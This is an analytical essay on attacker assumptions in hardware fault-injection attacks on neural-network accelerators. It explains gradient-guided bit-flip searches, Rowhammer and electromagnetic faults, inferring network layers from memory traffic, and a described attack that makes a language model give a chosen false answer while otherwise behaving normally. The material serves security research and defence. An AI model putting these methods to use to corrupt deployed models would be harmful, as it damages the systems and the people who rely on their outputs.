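# Attacker assumptions in fault-injection attacks on machine-learning accelerators: physical access, gradients and no knowledge of the model

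## What a threat model for hardware faults has to state

A fault-injection attack deliberately disturbs hardware so that it stores or computes a wrong value. *SoK*, a beginner's guide to the field (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), dates the oldest paper on the subject to 1975. That paper concerns accidental faults caused by cosmic rays in the digital circuits of satellites. In 1997, according to the same guide, a theoretical model showed that hardware faults could compromise encryption. Cryptographic chips have been the main target since then.

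Neural networks are a newer target. A network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds a *bias*, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are *activations*. Training sets the weights, and running the finished network on new inputs is *inference*. Inference often happens on an *accelerator*, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks, such as a graphics processor (GPU), a design loaded onto a reconfigurable chip (FPGA) or a dedicated inference chip. Someone who changes a weight on the accelerator changes what the network computes without altering its training or inputs.

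How worrying a fault attack is depends on what we assume the attacker has. A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, can reach, knows and can do. Papers on fault attacks make such different assumptions about these that two attacks with the same label may have almost nothing in common.

Attackers commonly cause faults in five ways. A voltage glitch briefly pushes the supply voltage out of its specified range, so signals arrive late and circuits store wrong values. A clock glitch causes the same kind of error by inserting irregular pulses into the chip's clock signal. In electromagnetic injection, a coil close to the chip emits a short pulse that disturbs the circuits beneath it. Laser injection shines a beam onto the bare silicon of an opened chip and can flip single bits. Rowhammer uses software to access the same rows of a memory chip so often that cells in neighbouring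 rows lose their charge and flip.

### Where a fault can land

Accelerators usually store weights, activations and instructions in different places. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a datacentre chip for inference, reads its weights from 8 GiB of DRAM (memory chips outside the processor) and keeps intermediate results in a 24 MiB buffer on the chip (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). The host server sends the instructions, which go into a separate buffer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes a similar split in a GPU, with small caches on the chip and a large DRAM beside it.

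Other devices store model data in different places. The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB inference accelerator, holds activations and partial results in on-chip memory and receives the whole compiled model over USB before it handles any request. *BARE-AI* (2026), a paper on built-in monitors for AI hardware, assumes that weights may be stored in off-chip DRAM or in on-chip SRAM or cache. The location matters because Rowhammer works only on DRAM, so an attacker who has no other method cannot alter weights stored in SRAM.

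A fault can strike a network's weights, its activations, the arithmetic or the program that runs it. *AFarePart* (2025), a method for dividing a network among edge accelerators to limit fault damage, separates weight faults, which flip bits in stored parameters, from activation faults, which flip bits in the inputs or intermediate results. Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, add faults in the arithmetic itself. Changing a parameter takes a memory fault, for example through Rowhammer, whereas making a multiplier or adder go wrong usually takes a timing fault, for example from a voltage glitch. *ObfusBFA* (2025), a defence against bit flips, assumes an attacker who can flip bits in the victim program's code as well as its data. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, point to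 flips in a program counter or in the record that steers a memory transfer, which simulations of flipped weights cannot reproduce.

How long the damage lasts depends on what the fault hit. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) distinguishes permanent faults, which leave bits stuck at 0 or 1, from transient faults, which flip a bit for a few cycles, usually one. A flipped weight fits neither description well, because the disturbance is brief but the error persists. Inference only reads the weights, so every later inference uses the wrong value until somebody reloads the model. A wrong activation lasts only until the next input overwrites it.

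Kučerák and colleagues measured lasting damage of this sort on the Neural Compute Stick by firing single electromagnetic pulses at it while it ran three image classifiers. At known hotspots, 18 to 31% of trials ended with top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the network's first guess is right) below 5%, and it stayed there until they reloaded the model. Other pulses lowered accuracy slightly, hung the device until a power cycle, or had no measurable effect. Pulses at an idle device with the model already loaded caused the same collapse, so an integrity check at load time would miss it. The stick has no published interface for reading its internal state, so the conclusion that corrupted stored data caused the collapse is an inference from how long it lasted.

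### What one flipped bit does

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends heavily on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode an integer e, and 23 fraction bits m, and its value is (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m. The weight 0.5 is 2^−1, so its e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes e to 11111110, or 254, and the weight to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping a lower bit can be harmless. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which becomes 0.15625828 when the 16th fraction bit flips.

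Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most trained weights lie in that range, so nearly every weight in a floating-point network is a potential target. Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of every parameter in eight small networks that recognize handwritten digits, and used shortcuts to estimate the effects of such flips in eleven larger image classifiers. In most of these networks, 40 to 50% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip alone reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. The share was only about half because the usual activation function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero, so a weight that becomes hugely negative tends to do little harm. In one digit network, replacing ReLU with a function that lets negative values through raised the vulnerable share from 50 to 99%.

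Inference hardware often uses *quantization* instead, storing each weight as a small integer with a shared scale. In two's complement, the usual notation for signed integers, an 8-bit code has the value −128·b7 + 64·b6 + … + 1·b0, where each b is 0 or 1. At a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 has the code 50, or 00110010 in binary. Flipping the leading bit, which is the sign bit, changes the code to 50 − 128 = −78 and the weight to −0.78. The weight moves by 1.28, the most that any single flip can move it at this scale. Flipping the lowest bit moves it by 0.01.

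Measurements bear the arithmetic out. In the digit networks of Hong and colleagues, quantization and binarization (weights of a single bit) cut the vulnerable share from 50% to 1 or 2%. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, aimed electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the parameters of four image classifiers. After one injection the floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy, while the 8-bit version of one network, VGG-11, still classified around 70% of images correctly. (One injection corrupts many bytes there, so this is a harsher test than a single flip.)

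Quantization does not limit the effect of a bit flip equally for every parameter. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that quantized networks keep a few parameters in wider formats. Biases are commonly 32-bit integers, and a flip in one of their upper bits changes the number by far more than 128 steps, the most that a single flip can move an 8-bit weight. An attacker who flips bits in the 8-bit weights at random will waste most of the flips, so most published attacks use gradients to find the bits worth flipping.

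### What a gradient is and what it takes to compute one

A network's *loss* is a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. The *gradient* contains one slope per weight, written ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. A large positive slope means that the network quickly gets worse as that weight increases.

A network with one weight illustrates what is needed to compute a gradient. Let the output be wx for an input x, let t be the correct answer (the label), and let the loss be ½(wx − t)². The gradient with respect to w is then (wx − t)x. For w = 0.5, x = 2 and t = 3, the gradient is −4, so an attacker increases the loss by lowering the weight. If w is 2 instead, the gradient is +2, and the attacker has to raise the weight. Computing the gradient requires the weight, the input, the label and the architecture, which here is a single multiplication.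 Real networks require the same four things. A forward pass computes the outputs and the loss, and a backward pass then computes the gradients layer by layer.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compute the gradient of the loss for single bits. By the chain rule, the gradient for bit i of an 8-bit weight is the weight's own gradient times the scale times the bit's place value (2^i, or −128 for the sign bit). Their search ranks the bits of each layer by the size of this gradient, tries the top candidates, and keeps the flip that raises the loss most. It needs only 128 or 256 images from the test set and no true labels, because the outputs of the undisturbed network serve as t. However, the attacker also needs the weights, since Abumandour and colleagues stress that choosing the most damaging bit this way requires gradients at the true parameter values.

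*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing gradients takes about 68 GB of memory for a language model with 8 billion parameters, including 16 GB for the parameters themselves, and about 108 GB for one with 13 billion. A chip built only for inference does not need the backward pass that computes gradients. In the standard procedure the paper describes, the attacker computes them elsewhere, on an offline copy of the model, records the positions of the best bits to flip, and later flips those bits in the victim's memory.

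### Goal, access, knowledge and fault capability

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goals. For hardware faults, it helps to split capabilities into access and fault capability, because two attackers with the same access can differ greatly in which bits they can alter.

The attacker's goal is either general damage or a chosen error. In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker wants the network to be wrong as often as possible. *Targeted* has at least two meanings. Abumandour and colleagues use it for an attack that makes the network mispredict specific inputs while preserving its accuracy on the rest. Almalky and colleagues use it for an attack that drives all inputs towards one class the attacker chooses. Thresholds for success also vary, and the number of bit flips an attack needs means little without one. Hong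 and colleagues call a parameter vulnerable when accuracy can fall by more than a tenth of its original value, so a drop from 90% to 80% qualifies. Rakin and colleagues, on a ten-class task, count flips until accuracy is below 11%, which is about the level of guessing. Breier and colleagues mention that fault attacks can also be used to recover secret parameters, plant a backdoor that a special input triggers, or make the system unresponsive.

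Access can mean possessing the device, running a process on the same machine as the victim, or only sending inputs and seeing outputs (queries). Tajik and Ganji associate possession with edge devices such as phones and cars, whose buyers have unlimited time with the hardware, and shared machines with the cloud, where an attacker can rent part of a chip. Lin and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who runs programs with ordinary user privileges on a GPU that the victim also uses. Queries alone don't flip bits, so a fault attack that uses them also needs another form of access.

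The injection method does not determine what access the attacker needs. Voltage faults, for example, do not always require physical access. The tenants of a shared FPGA draw on one power supply, and Tajik and Ganji describe circuits that draw so much power that they cause errors in another tenant's computation. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, use *remote* for hardware attacks of this kind, which the attacker performs from software. Possessing the device also does not imply knowledge of the model. The owner of a Neural Compute Stick has no documented way to read the state of a loaded model.

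An attacker's knowledge has more parts than the usual labels suggest. An attacker may have some of the architecture, weights, gradients, training data and test data without the rest, though it is doubtful that one could have the gradients without the weights. *ObfusBFA* adds knowledge of the software around the model, including the compiler settings, and Hong and colleagues include the model's placement in memory. Méndez Real and Salvador also describe a profiling phase, in which the attacker practises on an exact copy of the system, with full knowledge and control, before attacking a victim they know less about. A threat model that covers only the attack on the victim understates what the attacker needs.

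Cryptographers assume by default, following Kerckhoffs's principle, that the attacker knows every detail of a device except the secret key. Tajik and Ganji see neural networks as different, because the owner may also want to protect the network's structure, and because an attacker who recovers only imprecise parameters can still reproduce its outputs.

A threat model must also state which bits the attacker can flip, how many, and how precisely. Hong and colleagues distinguish a *surgical* attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location, from a *blind* one, who cannot control where the flip lands, and they vary this control independently of the attacker's knowledge of the model. Knowing the model gives their blind attacker no significant advantage, because the attacker cannot use that knowledge to target particular bits. The number of flips matters just as much. Lin and colleagues obtained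 eight flips across four banks of GPU memory, whereas *BARE-AI* allows for single flips, clusters within one memory word and bursts across neighbouring locations.

A threat model also has to state which bits flip. *AFarePart* models flips in the lowest bits of quantized weights, on the grounds that these faults are more frequent in low-power devices. Almalky and colleagues always flip the highest bit. In the 8-bit weight above, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 0.01, while flipping the highest changes it by 1.28, so a network's tolerance of low-bit faults is poor evidence that it would survive an attacker who can choose the bit.

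A threat model should also state the victim's defences. Lin and colleagues assumed that the GPU's error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair small errors, was off. According to *GPUThor* (2026), earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs flipped only tens of bits per memory bank, few enough for ECC to stop them. Its own attack targets GPUs with ECC on.

### One label, several attackers

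In a threat model, the terms *white-box*, *gray-box* and *black-box* describe only what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients given some inputs. A gray-box attacker knows part of the model. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and see outputs. These are the core meanings, but individual authors use all three terms more loosely.

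Méndez Real and Salvador treat the black box as the standard case, in which the architecture, parameters and training data are secret but the attacker can query the network with chosen inputs. Their gray-box attacker may know the layout of the architecture, or some of the weights and biases. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the training data. They study side channels, which leak information through timing, power or radiation. It makes sense to assume that a side-channel attacker starts without knowledge of the model, because the model is often what the attacker wants to steal, but that reason does not apply to a fault attacker who wants to cause damage.

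Tajik and Ganji use "white-box" to mean full access to weights and gradients, and they apply the term to the attack of Rakin and colleagues. That attacker has a small sample of test images but no training data, so would not count as white-box under Méndez Real and Salvador's definition. Hong and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an attacker who knows the model "at least partially", which most others would call gray-box.

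The term "gray-box" covers the widest range of attacker assumptions. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives as examples an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters and one who has similar training data. *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (2025) proposes another gray-box attack, the Gradual Bit-Flip Fault Attack (GBFA), which targets accelerators for graph neural networks.

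| Attacker in | Label | Architecture | Weights | Gradients | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | white-box (in Tajik and Ganji's usage) | yes | yes | yes | sample of test inputs | victim's memory, by Rowhammer |
| *ObfusBFA* | "strong attacker" | yes | yes | yes | training data | process on the same machine |
| *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* | gray-box | no | no | yes | test data | physical |
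| Almalky and colleagues | gray-box | yes | no | no | public data only | shared machine |
| Hong and colleagues | black-box | no | no | no | none | same machine |

Of the two gray-box attackers, one has gradients and the victim's test data but not the architecture, while the other has the architecture but no gradients and none of the victim's data.

Researchers disagree about what a given attack requires. Almalky and colleagues list their own attack as needing neither weights nor data, but Abumandour and colleagues list it as needing both, at least in part. They probably differ because the attacker computes vulnerability scores on a public model with the same architecture as the victim's, using the public model's weights and a public dataset. Whether this counts as knowing the victim's weights depends on how much they differ from the public ones, and the difference may be small if the victim's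 model is a lightly fine-tuned copy.

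## The case for assuming the attacker knows the whole model

Researchers who study bit-flip attacks (attacks that change single bits of a network's stored parameters) usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and every weight. Decent reasons support this assumption, even though it can look too generous to the attacker.

The weights may already be public. Training a network is expensive, and Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) argue in *DeepHammer* that services increasingly run pre-trained models published by others. An attacker can download the same file. The argument is weaker if the victim has *fine-tuned* the public model (trained it further on other data), because the attacker then has the starting weights, not the ones in use. Yao and colleagues mention fine-tuning only as a reason the architecture is easy to find out.

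Private weights can also leak. Yao and colleagues cite side-channel attacks that recover information about a model's parameters, though that information may not be exact enough to compute gradients.

The third argument, which holds even if no weights have ever leaked, is that leaked weights are hard to replace. Kerckhoffs's principle lets a defender rely on the secrecy of the key alone, which works because the owner can easily replace a leaked key. A company whose weights leak would have to train a new model and load it onto every device it has sold, so a defence that works only while the weights are secret may never recover from a single leak. Owners can still try to keep their weights secret, but they shouldn't count on succeeding.

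### What the attacker does with the weights

Rakin and colleagues treat the attack as an optimization problem, which is to flip at most a given number of weight bits so that the loss rises as much as possible. Nobody can solve this by trying every combination. ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights of 8 bits each, has about 93.5 million bits to choose from, and so more than 4 × 10^15 pairs of bits. Their method, *progressive bit search*, looks for one bit at a time:

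1. The attacker runs a small batch of inputs through a copy of the network and computes the gradient of the loss for every weight bit.
2. In each layer, the attacker takes the bit with the largest gradient (ignoring its sign), flips it, measures the loss on the batch, and flips it back.
3. The attacker compares the layers and keeps the one flip that raised the loss most.
4. With that flip in place, the attacker returns to step 1, and stops once accuracy is low enough or the allowed flips run out.

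The trial in step 2 is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a bit can only switch between 0 and 1. A flip is likely to help if the bit is 0 and its gradient is positive, or if the bit is 1 and its gradient is negative.

Suppose the loss is 0.5, the best flip in one layer raises it to 1.9, and the best flip in another raises it to 2.4. The attacker keeps the flip that gave 2.4 and recomputes all the gradients, because the flip changes the network and other bits may now matter more. Each flip kept requires one backward pass and one trial per layer. Testing every bit of ResNet-18 separately would take 93.5 million trials per flip.

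In 2019 this search reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% with a median of 13 bit flips over five runs. Random guessing would also achieve 0.1%, since the task has 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits of the same network lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. ResNet-50, about twice the size, took only 11 flips.

The attacker needs very little data. Rakin and colleagues tried batches of 16 to 256 images, and the attack was only slightly weaker with 16. Although they call the attack white-box, their attacker knows neither the training algorithm nor its settings.

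### From DeepHammer to language models

In the 2019 search, the attacker can flip any bit. Yao and colleagues dropped that assumption and used Rowhammer on real memory chips, where only some bits will flip. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, they still needed only 2 to 24 flips to reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing.

The threat model keeps nearly all of the white-box assumption, giving the attacker the architecture, the weight values and one batch of test data. It also lets the attacker's process map the victim's weight file into its own memory, read-only. An attacker who can do that can read the weights, so on such a machine the white-box assumption follows from the access assumption.

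Yao and colleagues concede that these requirements "may not be applicable in all scenarios", and they leave a "semi-black box" version to future work. In that version the attacker knows the architecture but not the exact weights. The attacker would send inputs to the victim's model and use the labels it returns to train a *surrogate model*, which the attacker owns and analyses in place of the victim's. The attacker would then search the surrogate for damaging bits and use the results to attack the victim's model.

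Six years later the white-box assumption is still standard. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, attack language models and give their attacker the architecture, the parameters and gradients computed on a few samples, but no training data. They describe this as similar to most previous work on bit-flip attacks. (Deliang Fan is a co-author of the 2019 search, *DeepHammer* and *TFL*, so the continuity between these three is partly one group's habit.)

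The goal has changed more than the assumed knowledge. Guo and colleagues want the model to give a false answer to a chosen question and to behave normally otherwise. In one experiment, the model was to name William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. Their loss function counts only the words of the false answer. They rank each weight by an *impact score*, the size of its gradient times the largest change that a permitted flip can make to it:

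impact score = |∂L/∂w| × max |Δw|

They then re-rank the best 100 candidates by how much each one advances the false answer and harms performance on unrelated material. For 8-bit integer weights, the product is essentially the bit gradient that Rakin and colleagues already used. The product makes more difference for floating-point weights, where flipping the bit in the same position can change one weight far more than another.

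Guo and colleagues flipped 3 to 14 bits to get false answers to two target questions from each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-8B, still solved 81 to 85% of a set of school mathematics problems afterwards, whereas an earlier attack that flips a single bit had left it able to solve almost none. All three models have published weights, so the white-box assumption is true for them.

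*ObfusBFA*, from a different group, calls this the conventional threat model and also gives the attacker the training data and knowledge of how the defence works. The defence inserts random dummy operations into the program, and the attacker lacks only the random numbers that the victim generates afresh and the transformed program that results from them. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely, with the random numbers serving as the key.

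### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The obvious objection is that attackers outside research don't work like this. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated ones. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and finding no incident that involved gradients. They also examined phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike the detector's training data, and the ones they studied more closely used decades-old tricks.

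The underlying argument is that an attacker will take whichever working route needs the fewest resources, so a threat model should include the resources an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues want these to cover human effort as well as computation. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) similarly complain in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice a model is part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states flatly that real attackers do not have white-box access to the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector.

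The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is stronger than the evidence for it. Apruzzese and colleagues end their 2023 slides on the question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". A victim will often not know how an attacker found a successful input, so a lack of recorded cases of attackers using gradients is weak evidence that none did.

The evidence also concerns attackers who manipulate a model's inputs, and only part of it applies to hardware faults. These attackers can often use trial and error instead of gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Randomly flipping bits in 8-bit weights is a much poorer substitute for gradients, because a single random flip causes no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time, according to Yao and colleagues. So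 the easy alternative that the economic argument relies on is mostly unavailable against quantized networks.

The objection is much stronger for floating-point networks. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to wreck a floating-point ResNet-18. An attacker who can flip that bit needs no gradients, so including them in the threat model adds little. The attacker's goal also matters. Someone who only wants a device to stop working can crash it or cut its power, but neither will make a language model give a particular false answer.

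The attacker also needs enough memory and time to compute the gradients. Almalky and colleagues estimated that this takes 68 GB of memory for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues ran their search on a server with two 80 GB GPUs. On the two models they timed, finding one bit took between 394 and 500 seconds, of which the gradients took only 15 or 16. Testing candidate flips took most of the rest. At that rate, finding four bits would take about half an hour, so gradients are not much of an obstacle at this model size for an attacker who can get time on such a server. They could be an obstacle for much larger models. If memory grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 400 billion would need more than 3 TB, or over 40 such GPUs.

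### When a worst case covers weaker attackers

Defenders of the white-box assumption can argue that it is justified even if it is unrealistic. An attacker who knows the whole model can do at least as much damage as one who knows less, so a network that survives the fully informed attacker should also survive less informed ones.

An analysis that assumes the attacker knows the whole model also bounds the damage from less informed attackers, provided they can cause only the fault patterns it allows. Let A be the set of allowed patterns, such as every way of flipping up to 20 bits in a network's 8-bit weights, and let D(A) be the greatest damage that any pattern in A can do. Let B be the set of patterns that another attacker can cause. If B is a subset of A, then D(B) ≤ D(A), because the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over all of it. This bound holds whatever the attacker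 knows. Knowledge helps an attacker find the damaging patterns, but an ignorant attacker who hits the same bits by luck does the same harm.

The condition holds in some useful cases. Yao and colleagues criticize the 2019 search as impractical because it assumes that an attacker can flip any bit. That assumption is an advantage when setting a bound, because the bits an attacker can flip in a particular memory chip are a subset of all the bits.

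The argument for assuming full knowledge fails when an attacker who knows less about the model can cause faults that the analysis left out. This happens easily, because knowing less about a model does not limit what someone can do to the hardware. A person who knows nothing about the network but has the device on a bench may be able to corrupt many bytes with one electromagnetic pulse, as Breier and colleagues did with a memory chip, and that can be far more than 20 bits. Other attackers might hit the 32-bit biases, the activations or the program code. An analysis of flips in 8-bit weights gives no bound for any of these attacks, even if it assumes its own attacker knows the whole model.

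The damage must also be of the same kind. After the flips that Guo and colleagues found, a model can keep much of its general ability and still give the attacker's answer to the target question. A limit on the loss of average accuracy therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who wants one false answer.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody computes D(A) for a large network. Progressive bit search is greedy, so it picks the most damaging next flip each time and may miss a more damaging combination. The damage it finds is therefore a lower bound on D(A), which can be far below the true value, whereas a defender needs an upper bound. On a floating-point version of Llama-3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues needed 41 flips when they ranked permitted flips by gradient alone, and 13 when they used the impact score. A defender who had tested only with the gradient ranking might have wrongly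 concluded that the model could withstand 20 flips.

Protecting the bits that a search finds does not solve this either. Yao and colleagues ran their search on an image classifier, marked the damaging bits it found as protected, and searched again among the rest. After ten rounds, the attack was hardly weaker.

The same problem appeared earlier in research on input attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that some defences had looked robust only because they disrupted the gradients that standard attacks follow. Attacks adapted to this got past seven of the nine defences the paper examined from one machine-learning conference. A defender who tests against a white-box attacker therefore also has to let that attacker adapt the search to the defence.

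## The case for physical access, gradients and test data without the model

An analysis that gives its attacker the whole model can miss attackers who know little about the network but can do more to the hardware. GBFA assumes an attacker roughly of this kind. Sanaz Kazemi Abharian and Sai Manoj Pudukotai Dinakarrao, who proposed the attack in *Bit-Flip Fault Attack*, call it gray-box and make five assumptions about the attacker:

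- The attacker has physical access to the accelerator that runs the victim's network.
- The attacker knows nothing about the model, its training data or its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).
- The attacker has access to the gradients.
- The attacker has the test dataset.
- The attacker can change only one bit in each attacked weight.

The victim is a *graph neural network*, which works on data made of nodes and links, such as molecules or social networks. In each layer, the network combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by weights shared by all nodes. After three layers, the numbers at a node depend on everything up to three links away.

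Kazemi and Pudukotai Dinakarrao published a later version of the work, *GBFA*, at ISQED 2026, a conference on electronic design. In its abstract, they describe faults in the accelerator's memory but do not mention physical access, gradients or test data. The assumptions above come from the 2025 paper.

### Who might have this much and no more

Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao defend little of this threat model. They name two ways to observe a memory bus and explain why a network's layers produce recognizable traffic on it, but they do not say where the attacker would get the gradients or the test data. One can still argue for most of the threat model.

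Physical access without knowledge of the model is the easiest of these assumptions to justify. A company may sell a device that runs a private neural network, and anyone who buys or steals one has the hardware without knowing the model. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same situation. Its attacker opens one device, learns about its network, and uses that knowledge against every other device with the same network. A fault attacker gains less from opening one device, because they must still inject a fault into each of the others. Damaging a device one already owns is also pointless unless someone else relies on it, as they might on a roadside sensor.

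Test data is also fairly easy to get if the network does a standard task. Researchers publish benchmark datasets, and an attacker who knows the task could collect and label examples. With graphs, however, an attacker who can run the test set also has much of the training data, though perhaps not its labels. To classify a test node, the network needs the features of its neighbours, and some of those are usually training nodes.

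The attacker's access to gradients is much harder to explain. The best argument is probably that some accelerators train networks as well as run them. Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao do not make this argument, but they mention that dedicated chips often use 32-bit floating-point numbers to stay precise in both training and inference. If a device kept training after it was sold, it would compute gradients and might write them to memory, where someone with physical access could try to read them. The attacker would also have to be able to read the values in memory, which is more than the attack needs to work out which layer is running.

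### Inferring the running layer from memory traffic

GBFA first infers which layer the accelerator is running. This step relies on the attacker's assumed physical access and needs no gradients, weights or test labels. The method closely follows that of Hu and colleagues, who published a later version in 2020 as DeepSniffer.

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who watches the link between the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU), and the bus between the GPU and its memory. The attacker sees which addresses the GPU reads or writes, and when, but not the data, so encrypting the data does not stop the attack.

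A GPU runs a network as a sequence of *kernels*, small programs that the main processor launches one after another. A single layer may take more than ten kernels, and a whole network from 65 to 1,500. For each kernel, the attacker records how long it ran, how much data it read and wrote, the ratios between these volumes, and its distance in the sequence from the earlier kernels whose results it uses. An attacker who relies on these features alone misidentifies about 30% of kernels. The order of the layers helps correct these errors, because designers build networks in similar ways and rarely, for example, put a fully connected layer straight after a convolution.

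Hu and colleagues treat this as a problem like speech recognition, where a program has to turn many short sounds into fewer words. They train a recurrent network to predict the layer sequence L* from the kernel features X by minimizing

cost = −log P(L*|X)

P(L*|X) is the total probability of all the ways to line up the kernels with the layers. If four kernels belong to a convolution followed by a ReLU, the convolution may account for one, two or three of them, and the total includes all three cases. The training examples therefore don't have to mark where each layer begins.

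The attacker can then work out how the layers connect. During inference, the accelerator reads weights from memory but writes only activations, which it later reads back. So if one layer reads an address that another layer wrote, it must be using that layer's output. The volume of traffic also gives the approximate size of each layer, but none of this reveals the weights.

The error measure is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence. One wrong layer in 25 gives 0.04. Hu and colleagues report rates from 0.017 to 0.132 on seven image classifiers. Adding 30% random noise to the read and write volumes raised the average error on their validation set from 0.08 to 0.16. They used NVIDIA's own profiling software to produce the measurements that a probe would give, instead of probing a bus,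 so their results show how much an attacker can learn from the traffic if they can record it well.

Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker even without the weights. Hu and colleagues built surrogates of a ResNet-18 and used them to create images that the ResNet-18 would misclassify as a chosen class. The images succeeded 15 to 26% of the time when the surrogates came from unrelated families of networks, 43% when they were related ResNets, and 76% when they had the extracted architecture.

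GBFA uses nearly the same features, but replaces the recurrent network with a hidden Markov model. Each state represents a layer, and the model learns how likely each layer is to follow another. Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao report low error rates, from 0.020 to 0.062, but their networks have only two to five layers. GraphSAGE, one of the four types they tested, has two. If the predicted sequence contains only those two layers, a single mistake makes the error at least 0.5, so an average of 0.06 would mean that at least 88% of the predictions were perfect.

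These rates may not carry over to a real accelerator. *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* does not describe how the memory traces were recorded. It mentions kernels and a GDDR bus, which belong to a graphics card, but its base accelerator, ReGNN, is a dedicated chip with high-bandwidth memory. Chipmakers usually mount that memory in the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to probe. ReGNN also keeps intermediate results in an on-chip cache to reduce memory traffic, which could hide some of the reads and writes that Hu and colleagues rely on.

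Hu and colleagues, however, consider dedicated accelerators easier to analyse than GPUs, because they have fewer software layers and a simpler memory system. *NeuroPlug* (2024), a defence against such leaks, lists earlier attacks that infer a network's structure from its memory traffic, including one on accelerators for networks with many zero weights. Layer inference is therefore plausible on this kind of hardware, even if GBFA's error rates are weak evidence of how well it would work.

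Someone must also train the predictor on traces from networks whose layers are known, a requirement the threat model leaves out. Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks for this purpose and ran them on the same kind of GPU. GBFA's attacker would presumably need a similar accelerator to collect such traces. By the end of this stage, the attacker would know the victim's layer sequence, so "no knowledge of the model" can only describe the attacker at the start.

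### Choosing bits in randomly selected weights

GBFA then picks weights at random from one layer and uses gradients to choose a bit in each. The progressive search of Rakin and colleagues instead uses gradients to compare bits across the whole network. The GBFA attacker sets a rate, such as one weight in a hundred, and raises it or moves to another layer if the damage is too small. The paper calls this the *bit error rate*, but the flip counts show that it is the share of weights changed. At a rate of one in ten, for example, flipping one bit in each chosen 32-bit weight changes only one bit in 320.

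The flip rule allows only flips that should raise the loss:

| Current bit | Gradient for the bit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | flip to 1 |
| 0 | negative | leave |
| 1 | positive | leave |
| 1 | negative | flip to 0 |

The rule uses the gradients, which the threat model allows, but it also needs the bit's current value. An attacker who can apply the rule to any bit of a weight can read the whole weight, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the model.

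The gradients also matter less here than they seem to. As in the search of Rakin and colleagues, each bit's gradient is the weight's gradient times a number that depends on the bit, so all 32 bits of a weight share the weight's gradient as a factor. If the attack ranks bits by the size of their gradients, the order within one weight depends only on the weight's value and the number format. The loss adds the sign, which determines whether a flip is allowed. For a weight of 0.5, the top exponent bit is 0 and would normally rank first, since flipping it changes the weight most. The attack would flip this bit if the loss rises with the weight, and otherwise leave it alone. The paper does not explain how the attack calculates gradients for the bits of a floating-point number, so the actual ranking may be different.

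After a flip, the attacker runs the network again and measures its loss and test accuracy, although in the pseudocode this check comes after a whole batch of flips. Measuring accuracy requires a labeled test set, and the attacker also has to feed inputs to the network and see its outputs. An attacker with a copy of the model could do this offline, but GBFA's attacker supposedly has none. Every trial would therefore have to happen on the victim's device, where any failed attempt could leave damage behind.

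### What the experiments measured

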